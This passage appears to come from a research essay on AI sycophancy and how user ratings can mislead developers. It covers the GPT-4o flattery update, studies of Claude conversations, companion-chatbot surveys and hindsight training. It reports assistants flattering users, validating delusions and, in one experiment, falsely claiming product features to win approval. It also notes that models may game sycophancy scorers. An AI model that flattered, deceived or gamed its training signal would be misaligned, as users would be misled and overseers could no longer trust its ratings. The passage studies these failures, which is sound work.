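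PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed made them less so.

One experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows that ratings are a poor guide to influence, because a user who gives an assistant a low rating may still have been influenced by its advice. The researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People who thought a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted it more. But the label made no significant difference to how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

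The results can be explained more simply if the agreeing chatbot changed what people believed about the dispute, not their values. Suppose the teacher has quarrelled with a colleague over a classroom booking, and she thinks people should apologise when they are at fault. If the assistant convinces her that the colleague was to blame, she will see no need to apologise, but she will still hold the same principle. She will also rate the assistant highly because she believes it was right. To show that her values had changed, researchers would have to find that she had become less willing to apologise even for things she admits were her fault.

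### Self-reports and the researchers' choice of outcome

Nearly all these outcomes are self-reported, so they may have the same weaknesses as the ratings they are used to criticise. Random assignment reduces this problem because generous and harsh raters end up in both groups, but it does not help if the assistant changes how people answer. For example, a user in a good mood after being praised might give higher scores for everything.

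A general good feeling is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because it would have raised helpfulness ratings in the study by Kirk and colleagues and should have made people in the sycophancy experiments more willing to make amends, not less. Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. This is a bigger concern for the study by Luettgau and colleagues, because its participants knew it was about advice and may have felt they ought to have followed the advice.

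A few outcomes come closer to measuring behaviour. One is the goodbye choice, and another is the messages that Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in an imagined dispute. After a critical reply from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. But nobody sent these messages, and in at least one experiment the instructions asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which invited them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

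A harder objection to answer is that researchers, not users, decided which outcomes matter. Cheng and colleagues treat less willingness to make amends as a harm. In the imagined disputes, they could at least cite the forum's verdict. For the live chats, they deliberately chose conflicts in which either side might have a case, and nobody established who was at fault. Someone who always apologises to a domineering sister may be better off after hearing, for once, that she did nothing wrong. A person may also value a chatbot's company for its own sake, even if it doesn't improve her score on a loneliness scale.

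Comparing users' own judgments with each other partly avoids this problem. Kirk and colleagues' participants themselves found the warm chatbots more engaging but no more helpful. The teacher might reasonably want a warm chatbot on a Friday night and care only about useful help when preparing for a job interview. A single preference rating would not show this, but asking her about both enjoyment and usefulness would at least show that she has a choice to make.

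Kirk, Luettgau, Cheng and their colleagues report no measure of values in Schwartz's sense. Their experiments show that an assistant can change ratings, beliefs about a dispute, reported behaviour and how much people say they want AI companionship. A stronger wish for AI companionship could be the start of a change in values if it led someone to care less about human company in general, but it could equally be a new taste, like a liking for podcasts. Kirk and colleagues did collect some data closer to values. Each week, their participants talked to the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers planned to report those results in a separate paper.

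## Records from assistants in public use

In the randomised experiments, researchers chose the chatbot and usually the task, and nobody used it for longer than a month. Companies have records of assistants that people chose themselves and used for their own work, quarrels and worries. These records cover far more conversations, and the consequences for users are real. But people decided how much to use the assistant and whether to rate it, so differences in ratings may only reflect differences between the people. In the best-known case, a company drew the wrong conclusion from users' approval even though it had compared two versions on separate groups of users before a release.

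### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that determine a reply's reward in training.

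The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who chat with each new model before release thought its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, some of them were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which the company had no release test for. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than a few testers' impressions.

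The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. ChatGPT was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably made the problem worse. Memory also seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so it can't show how much the data contributed. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot with different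 weights on hearts, and their experiment is better evidence that user approval can make a model warmer.

The A/B test is in some ways more instructive than the training. If OpenAI assigned users at random, as companies normally do in such tests, users probably did prefer the new version. But the test didn't show whether they preferred it because it helped them more or because it praised them more.

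Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, investigated the same events for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, a more specific warning than the one in OpenAI's account. If the newspaper is right about the return visits, what users said and did both favoured the sycophantic version, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem, which the testers noticed by reading the replies.

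### After the withdrawal

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead.

A later score would help with some kinds of bad advice, because it would count against the assistant if the teacher likes a suggestion on the day but regrets it a month later. But, as the formal models of training showed, a longer horizon can also reward flattery that has changed what she wants from feedback.

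In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. According to the New York Times, the sycophantic version had done best on return visits.

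OpenAI tried a different remedy for its next major model, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar approach to conversations with people in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

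An assistant cannot improve its score on these measures by winning over the user. But a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects (Goodhart's law again). These measures also don't track long-term satisfaction.

Some users disliked the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly people had bonded with the earlier models, including people who showed no sign of delusions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Their complaints were presumably sincere, but users made them after months with the older model. Some may have always valued that warmth, and others may have come to want it through use, as people did in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

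### Approval of conversations that may mislead

The GPT-4o episode concerns one update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more general link between users' approval and possible harm in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team defines values much as Schwartz does and distinguishes three ways in which an assistant could lead a person away from the truth or from her own values:

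| Kind of distortion | How a conversation could lead to it | Sign that it may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a false or doubtful belief | The user adopts the belief and acts on it |
| Value judgment | The user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | The user regrets or resents accepting its verdict |
| Action | The assistant makes personal decisions for the user, or writes messages that she sends unchanged | The user regrets following it |

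A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for each kind of distortion. If the teacher asks whether she is a bad mother for working in the evenings and simply accepts the answer, the conversation has the potential to distort her judgment, even though she may have reached the same answer herself.

Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations (about 720)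 and actions in 0.018% (about 270), but found no such signs for value judgments. They expect that they missed cases, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to tell the assistant.

These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but the analysis counted only moderate and severe cases, so classifying a mild case one level too high would add it to the count.

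Sharma and colleagues studied the link with approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the sample as a whole, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users seemed to have made a value judgment or taken an action that was not their own.

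One explanation is that ratings reflect harm mainly when the user notices it. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to object. People had more reason to object if they had sent a message that didn't sound like them and seen it damage a relationship.

This explanation is plausible, but the test is partly circular. The researchers used regret as one sign of distorted judgments and actions, and people who say they regret taking an assistant's advice will tend to rate it badly. Suppose 100 people send AI-written messages that misrepresent their feelings. Twenty realise this and complain to the assistant, and 4 of those still give a thumbs-up. The other 80 never notice, and 64 of them give a thumbs-up. The true approval rate is 68%, but a researcher who can identify only those who complained will find a rate of 20%.

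The result for false beliefs has the opposite problem, because the signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is also a way of thanking the assistant. The method therefore tended to pick out grateful users in this case and regretful users in the others. To learn how harm affects ratings, researchers would need to identify the harm without using the person's reaction to it.

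The finding about potential is less circular, because it doesn't require the user to express regret or gratitude. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, so it can't be explained alone by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. But people who regularly ask an assistant to decide for them may like it more to begin with, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked what they thought. These users may also have good reasons for wanting a direct answer, and the researchers accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

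### A preference model close to neutral

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between replies. Anthropic had trained this one to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a distorting reply from an assistant. They kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the preference model tended to score distorting replies higher, they should have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew.

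These replies became neither much more nor much less common. The preference model therefore seems to create less of an incentive for them than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness. It also does little to prevent them, since training an assistant to score well on it would leave them about as common as before. The invented conversations are not typical of real use, so the comparison with the thumbs ratings is loose.

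What counted as a distorting reply is also debatable. In one conversation, a tired user with a report due hadn't eaten by 1pm and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The researchers show two replies, both of which recommended eating first. The grader objected to the one that gave firm orders and approved of the one that ended by asking what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the firm orders higher (0.84 versus −0.14). Many hungry people who were behind schedule would probably prefer the firm orders too, and would still prefer them the next day.

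### A year with AI companions

Single conversations can't show what happens to a person over months of use. Two surveys of people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, come closer to showing this. The first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), questioned 1,131 American adults once. Those who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing. People with few friends and relatives were also more likely to be looking for companionship, so the companionship seekers' low wellbeing may have preceded their chatbot use.

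In the second survey, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) questioned 1,182 users, then questioned 439 of them again, on average about a year later. The wellbeing score was the average of their ratings, from 1 to 7, of six statements about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. The researchers also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

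People who used the chatbots heavily at first still tended to do so a year later, and they used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Initial use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing after adjusting for people's initial wellbeing and later use. But people who were using the chatbots heavily at the second survey reported slightly lower wellbeing than their first score would predict. Each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would be 0.12 points on a ten-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5.

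Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person. The paper's estimates suggest that this accounts for a little over a quarter of the link between heavy use and lower wellbeing, although the paper concludes that it is the main explanation. The path from intensity of use to wellbeing through time in person is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, which leaves −0.06 that time in person doesn't account for. The −0.06 is no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

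### What the dropout correction does

Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. About 60% of the original group were no longer active there. The researchers could still reach roughly 480 people, and 439 of them returned, so only a few people can have stayed away because they disliked the second survey. But those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, had used the chatbots less intensively and had completed more tasks on Prolific.

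Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman to correct for this. It has two steps:

- Estimate each person's chance of returning from what the first survey recorded, such as wellbeing, chatbot use and age, together with the number of tasks completed on Prolific.
- Add a term to the wellbeing equation that is larger for people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so.

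Someone who was unlikely to return but did probably had a reason that the survey didn't measure. If such reasons are related to wellbeing, the extra term should capture this. The number of past tasks is useful because it strongly predicts who returns but probably has little to do with changes in wellbeing. In the main wellbeing equations, the extra term was close to zero, which is mildly reassuring. But the method works only if the model of who returns is right, and it can't recover what happened to the people who left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bias from unmeasured causes may remain.

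The correction also doesn't establish cause and effect. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Heavy use may have led people to see less of their friends and become unhappier. It's equally possible that people fell out with their friends, became unhappy and turned to a chatbot for company. The researchers also tried replacing later use with various mixtures of earlier and later use. The link stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. We would expect this if unhappiness led to chatbot use, but also if only recent use affects wellbeing.

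An outside event, such as losing a job, could also have caused all three changes. Settling the direction of causation would require an experiment that randomly asked some people to use the chatbot less. Even with the timing resolved, the study would show whether chatbot use affects wellbeing, not whether users valued the chatbot's company enough to accept lower wellbeing.

### Who presses the button

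A company's records of ratings leave out even more than the Character.AI survey did, because people rate only a tiny share of replies, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot. The assistant can also affect who leaves a rating. Suppose two versions of an assistant each have 1,000 conversations, and each pleases 700 users and disappoints 300. With the first version, 1% of each group leaves a rating, giving 7 thumbs-ups and 3 thumbs-downs, or 70% approval. The second version ends with a warm goodbye that makes pleased users twice as likely to leave a rating. It gets 14 thumbs-ups and 3 thumbs-downs, or 82% approval, although it pleased the same number of users. Assigning the versions at random would not prevent this, because users decide whether to leave a rating after talking to the assistant.

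Changes in who gives ratings can also create a trend. In the sample of rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues suggest that improving models may be part of the reason. As an assistant makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people press thumbs-down over broken code, so other conversations make up a larger share of those rated. If 6 of 100 rated conversations are worrying and 30 complaints about code disappear, the worrying share rises from 6% to 8.6%. The observed rise also appeared within the riskiest subject areas, so a shift in topics can't explain all of it. The researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

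### Who stays

Users can also stop using the assistant altogether. Suppose 100 people rate an assistant in January, and by June it has become worse for everyone:

| Group | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 50 people rate it 9 | 50 people rate it 8 |
| Dissatisfied users | 50 people rate it 3 | 10 people rate it 2 |
| Average rating | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Every remaining user has lowered her rating by a point, but the average has risen by a point, from 6.0 to 7.0, because 40 unhappy users have left. The company can find the decline by comparing only the 60 people who rated the assistant both times, whose average fell from 8.0 to 7.0. It still won't know how the other 40 would have rated the assistant in June. If their ratings had also dropped by a point, to 2, the June average for all 100 people would have been 5.0.

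Dropout can also distort an average in the other direction. In the Character.AI study, average life satisfaction was 4.99 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned had been less happy from the start, so some of the apparent fall comes from who answered, though the two averages alone don't show how much.

People also leave for reasons other than dissatisfaction. Some have finished what they came to do, and others have changed their minds about what matters to them. If the teacher decides she wants her evenings back, she may give up the committees and the assistant that helped her run them. The last rating the company has from her would then be the 9 she gave before the adoption, and it would never see the 4.

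## Study designs that separate values, rating habits and the assistant's influence

A company whose ratings rise needs a second measurement to find out why. In the score equation, S = a + bJ + m + e, the rise could come from a change in the user's leniency (a), the size of her steps on the scale (b), her judgment of the assistant (J), her mood (m) or error (e). Each design in the table adds a measurement that depends on only some of these.

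| Design | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| Asking the same question again | Error (e), and also mood (m) if a few days pass |
| Rating fixed fictional cases | Use of the scale (a and b) |
| Writing down values before first use | The part of J that depends on values |
| Re-rating old conversations blind | Changes in the user, as opposed to changes in the assistant's work |
| Rating again once the outcome is known | The part of J that depends on false beliefs |
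| Assigning different assistants at random | The assistant's total effect on S |
| A period without the assistant | Lasting effects, as opposed to passing ones |
| Choices that cost the user something | J, without a scale and so without a or b |
| Judgments by people who know the user | J, without the user's own leniency or mood |

### Noise and the use of the scale

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% chose differently the second time, compared with the 50% expected if people answered at random. Neither better wording nor spending more than about ten seconds on the question made a clear difference to this rate.

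Values don't change in a few minutes, so differences like these give an estimate of e. A mood usually lasts longer and affects both answers, so researchers have to wait a few days before asking again if they want to include m. Either estimate is valid only if people don't repeat an answer they remember. In an earlier study with the same set-up, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question, but those questions were detailed comparisons of two options, whereas the teacher will certainly remember giving her assistant an 8 five minutes ago. Repetition also can't detect a bias that is present both times, such as two extra points for flattery.

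Anchoring vignettes measure leniency. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people how much say they had in government, then had them rate fictional people on the same scale. One was collecting signatures for clean water, and another could not vote and suffered in silence. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in the ratings should come from how people use the scale.

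Suppose the teacher rates two fictional assistants every month, one that ignores half its instructions and one that makes a single small mistake. She gives them 3 and 7 in March, and 4 and 6 in April. If we set a to 0 and b to 1 in March, her April values are

b = (6 − 4) / (7 − 3) = 0.5

a = 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5

She rates her own assistant 6 in both months, but her April 6 corresponds to (6 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 7 on her March scale, so her judgment has risen by a point. The method fails if she gives both cases the same rating, because the divisor b is then zero. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* notes that some people do this and that others reverse the intended order.

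The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people use the scale in the same way for the fictional cases as for their own, and vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands each case in the same way. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their physical and mental functioning, partly by comparing the ratings with objective measures. Both assumptions failed, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia, while vignette equivalence held within only some of those countries.

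Following the same people avoids comparisons between countries, but it has not worked well either. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (2020), Topp, Heesen and colleagues asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 fictional patients. Three to six months later, 93 of them rated the same cases again. Agreement between the two occasions ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. An individual's rating typically moved by about 20 points out of 100, but the changes went in both directions, so the averages mostly stayed about the same. Some of the movement is explained by the coarse questionnaire, in which a single step on one question could be worth 25 points.

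Topp and colleagues also asked patients to think aloud as they rated. Three researchers compared the explanations of 20 patients and could not agree on how to tell whether someone had reasoned differently the second time. This suggests that response shift may be hard to detect by asking people how they reached their answers.

*Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* had better results, with only small changes in each patient's vignette ratings. Its vignettes covered several aspects of health at once, and the researchers reminded patients to identify with the person described. Topp and colleagues also tried broad vignettes but dropped them because people found them too long and complex. Until researchers know which approach works for assistants, vignettes are better suited to groups than to individuals. An error of 20 points out of 100 is 2 points on a ten-point scale,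 as large as the teacher's original rise from 6 to 8.

Another problem is that people judge the assistants in vignettes by their own values. If the teacher comes to care more about her evenings, she will probably give a higher rating to a fictional assistant that protects its user's evenings, and a researcher could easily mistake this for leniency.

Some of the calibration questions that Benjamin and colleagues used offer a way round this because they ask about things unrelated to values, such as the darkness of a circle. But the researchers estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in how people use scales is common to all topics, so the teacher could rate circles exactly as before and still have become more lenient about assistants.

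Benjamin and colleagues also tested people again, typically after seven weeks. Nearly 90% of the variation in the size of people's steps had persisted, but only about half of the variation in leniency. Comparing a person's ratings with her earlier ones therefore removes only part of the effect of her leniency. Corrections for one individual are also biased and noisy when based on only a few calibration questions, so they correct averages and other group statistics.

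### Earlier values and old conversations

Suppose that before the teacher first uses the assistant, she writes down that she wants blunt criticism of her lesson plans and no school work after seven. In September she rates the assistant's recent work twice in one sitting, first by that statement and then by what matters to her now. She gives it a 5 and then an 8. Both ratings cover the same work, so better work can't explain the gap. Leniency and mood are unlikely to explain it either, since they should affect both ratings about equally, so her priorities have probably changed.

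This design assumes that the user's written statement of her values was complete and that she still reads it as she meant it. A value she forgot to include will look like a new one. After six months of flattery, she may also count milder criticism as "blunt". If she had already used another assistant for years before writing the statement, it may reflect that assistant's influence. The statement is more useful for detecting change than for deciding whether the assistant served her well.

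Asking a user to rate old conversations again can also show whether the user has changed. Health researchers use a similar method, the then-test, in which patients rate their earlier health again. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, patients took the test six months after brain tumour surgery, and a nurse told them not to try to recall and copy their first answers. The teacher has an advantage over these patients because she can reread the conversations. The company could mix her March conversations with her September ones and hide the dates, her earlier ratings and the version of the assistant.

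If she rated the March conversations 6 at the time and rates them 8 now, she has changed. If she still rates them 6 but rates the September ones 8, the assistant's work has probably improved. Comparing her ratings across conversations can also help separate leniency from a change in values. Leniency would raise all her ratings, whereas a change in priorities might raise her ratings of conversations that saved her time and lower her ratings of those spent polishing emails.

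The blinding won't be perfect, because she may recognise a conversation about the school play and will often know how things turned out. Her standards may also vary for no lasting reason. *Response shifting* describes a study in which cancer patients changed the group they compared themselves with between answers in 152 of 342 pairs (44%).

### Ratings after the outcome

Sharma and colleagues note that most of the data used to train preference models captures short-term preferences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why relying on such data can reward deception. People who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators an outcome before they rate the advice. Real outcomes take time and could expose people to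 harm, so a language model simulates them.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advises customers in a shop:

- The chatbot can see the prices and features of three products. The customer, played by another language model, has to ask about them.
- The customer wants something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one product or none.
- The customer then compares two chatbots' service and picks the better one. In standard training this happens straight away. In hindsight training, the customer first learns more about the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
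- Training makes the preferred kind of service more common.

The researchers measured the real benefit separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8. Under standard training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features the products didn't have. Under hindsight training, satisfaction and real benefit both rose.

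Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots and rate it from 1 to 5, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Chatbot's training | Rating before | Rating after | Real benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Regret is based on whether buyers kept or returned the product. The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that asked only once would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that waiting for the outcome can expose false beliefs.

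It is much weaker evidence about values, because the researchers told participants what to look for and the outcome was a single fact that anyone could check. Hindsight training also barely reduced sycophancy on a general test, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667. The score after standard training was 0.700.

The method also requires that the assistant's advice not affect how people see the outcome. This is easy to arrange in a simulated shop, but in real life the teacher may ask the assistant that recommended her new job whether the job is going well, and its answer could influence her view.

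Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Companies would follow up with users days or weeks later, use the answers for evaluation at first, and train on them only if they prove valid. One difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which replies contributed to a later result. If the teacher receives 200 replies in a month and then gives a single score, the company can't tell from the score which replies helped.

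They suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone to live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too soon. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards. All three are untested proposals. The third deals with the delay most directly, but an assistant could also reduce reported regret by persuading users that they have nothing to regret.

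### Different assistants, or none

A randomised comparison measures all the assistant's effects together, but researchers can narrow them down by changing only one thing, for example by giving two groups the same advice in different tones. It is hard to change only the tone, however. In the four-week experiment, the steering vector that made a chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic.

To test whether an assistant changes values, researchers could give both groups a values questionnaire before and after. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.53, as they did a year apart in the Dutch panel, then an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires roughly

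people per group = 15.7 × (1 − 0.53²) / d²

A study would need about 1,130 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1. The four-week experiment had 2,028 people, so it would have come close to that group size if it had compared only two chatbots.

Researchers could also randomly assign some users to go two weeks without the assistant. These users can't rate its recent work, but they can answer questions about their values and re-rate old conversations. If the teacher's taste for flattery fades, it probably depended on regular exposure. But she may be irritated at losing a useful tool mid-term, or she may switch to another assistant, much as people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. If the taste lasts, it isn't necessarily more her own, since the effects of successful manipulation could easily last longer than two weeks.

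### Costly choices and other people's judgments

Suppose the company offers the teacher the usual flattering feedback for free or candid feedback for $5 a month. Choosing doesn't involve a rating scale, so a and b can't affect the result, and the price gives her a reason to think about what she wants. The test assumes that she understands the options and can afford them. Five dollars may matter more to a trainee than to a head teacher, so asking for time instead, such as 20 minutes of revising a lesson plan, may be fairer in some ways.

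Her mood, habits and beliefs can still affect what she chooses, and the assistant can influence all of them. Having her choose a week in advance, from a description the assistant didn't write, would help. The phone users who set themselves time limits for the following day made this kind of choice.

Her husband could also judge how well the assistant serves what she cares about. His own leniency and moods would affect his judgment, but they are unlikely to change whenever hers do. However, he sees only part of her life and hears about the assistant mostly from her. He may also want her to have free evenings for his own reasons. A colleague would probably make different mistakes, so a change that he and the colleague both noticed would be stronger evidence, though less so if all three people used the same assistant.

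### An invented example

Suppose 60 teachers rate an assistant in March and again in September, and their average rating rises by 1.4 points. Over the same period, their ratings of a fixed set of vignettes rise by 0.5 points. The company also made the assistant's manner warmer that summer. In a separate experiment, the company randomly assigns 140 other teachers to the old or new manner, keeping the advice the same, and the new manner scores 0.6 points higher.

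| Part | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise | 1.4 | ± 0.4 |
| Drift in vignette ratings | 0.5 | ± 0.5 |
| Effect of the new manner | 0.6 | ± 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | ± 0.8 |

The remainder is 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, its margin of error is √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.8, so the remainder could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.1. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about sixteen times as many teachers.

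The subtraction assumes that the parts add up and don't overlap. If the warmer manner also made teachers more lenient towards the fictional assistants, the calculation subtracts some of its effect twice. With an overlap of 0.2, the remainder would be 0.5. The score equation also multiplies b by J, so if both increase, part of the rise in the score comes from the two increases combined.

The relative sizes of the effects are also doubtful. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-estimated more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers, allowing for slightly unequal steps on the scale. Effects rarely changed sign, but comparisons of their size became unreliable. The company can be fairly confident that warmth raised ratings, but not that its effect was larger than the drift in the vignettes.

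Even a remainder of exactly 0.3 would not establish that the teachers' values had changed, because it includes everything the other measurements missed, such as better work, new beliefs about the work, and improved mood after the summer holidays. Values could also have changed without leaving a remainder. If the teachers had come to care more about their evenings, they might have rated some of the fictional assistants higher as a result, and that change would be included in the 0.5. The company needs direct evidence of changed values, such as the teachers' stated priorities in March and September, or a blind re-rating in which some old conversations go up and others go down.

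### Growth or manipulation

Suppose the company runs all of these studies and the results agree. Teachers randomly given the new assistant come to put family above promotion, while the others do not. The teachers who changed still use the scale as they did before, and the change lasts through three months without the assistant. They turn down extra paid work, their partners notice the difference, and the teachers are glad of the change.

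The company would have excellent evidence that its assistant had caused a lasting change in the teachers' values and that the teachers endorse the change, but it still wouldn't know whether this was growth or manipulation. The assistant might have added up the teachers' working hours and asked whether they were happy with the total, or it might have remarked every evening on how lonely their ambitious colleagues seemed. Both approaches could produce the same results, because people tend to use their new values to judge how their values have changed.

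In this case, transcripts would show which method the assistant had used, but somebody would still have to decide which methods are acceptable. That is harder to decide in some cases, such as when an assistant tells a user only true facts that favour spending more time with family, and the user would have welcomed the same facts from a friend. More data about the user won't settle whether that was acceptable, because the disagreement is about how it is right to influence someone.

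### Burden, privacy and dropout

King and colleagues usually ask about five to seven vignettes for each question, so each person gives six to eight ratings instead of one. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried using pictures because written vignettes take time and effort. Adding a 57-item values questionnaire and ten old conversations would make the monthly rating take an evening. Teachers who have started to protect their evenings would probably be among the first to drop out, so the study would lose the people whose values had changed.

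The company could instead give each person only one or two of the tasks, chosen at random. This would also reduce the risk that the questions change people's answers, but nobody would complete the full set, so comparing measures for the same person would be harder. Dropout can also undermine random assignment. If 30 of 100 users stop using a candid assistant and 10 of 100 stop using a warm one, the remaining users in the two groups may no longer be alike.

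Blind re-rating requires the company to store private conversations for months, and asking a husband for his judgment may reveal what his wife told the assistant. Researchers also need some record of what happened next if they want to study outcomes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept participants' browsing history in the participants' own browsers and asked to see it only after a relevant event, for a stated period. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. These precautions are sensible, but people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

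### Measures kept out of training

If one of these measures proved especially trustworthy, the company would be tempted to train on it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with reward models that shows the risk. The target score kept rising, while a separate and better measure rose at first and then fell. Liang and colleagues could detect the harm in their simulated shop because they had not used the real benefit in training.

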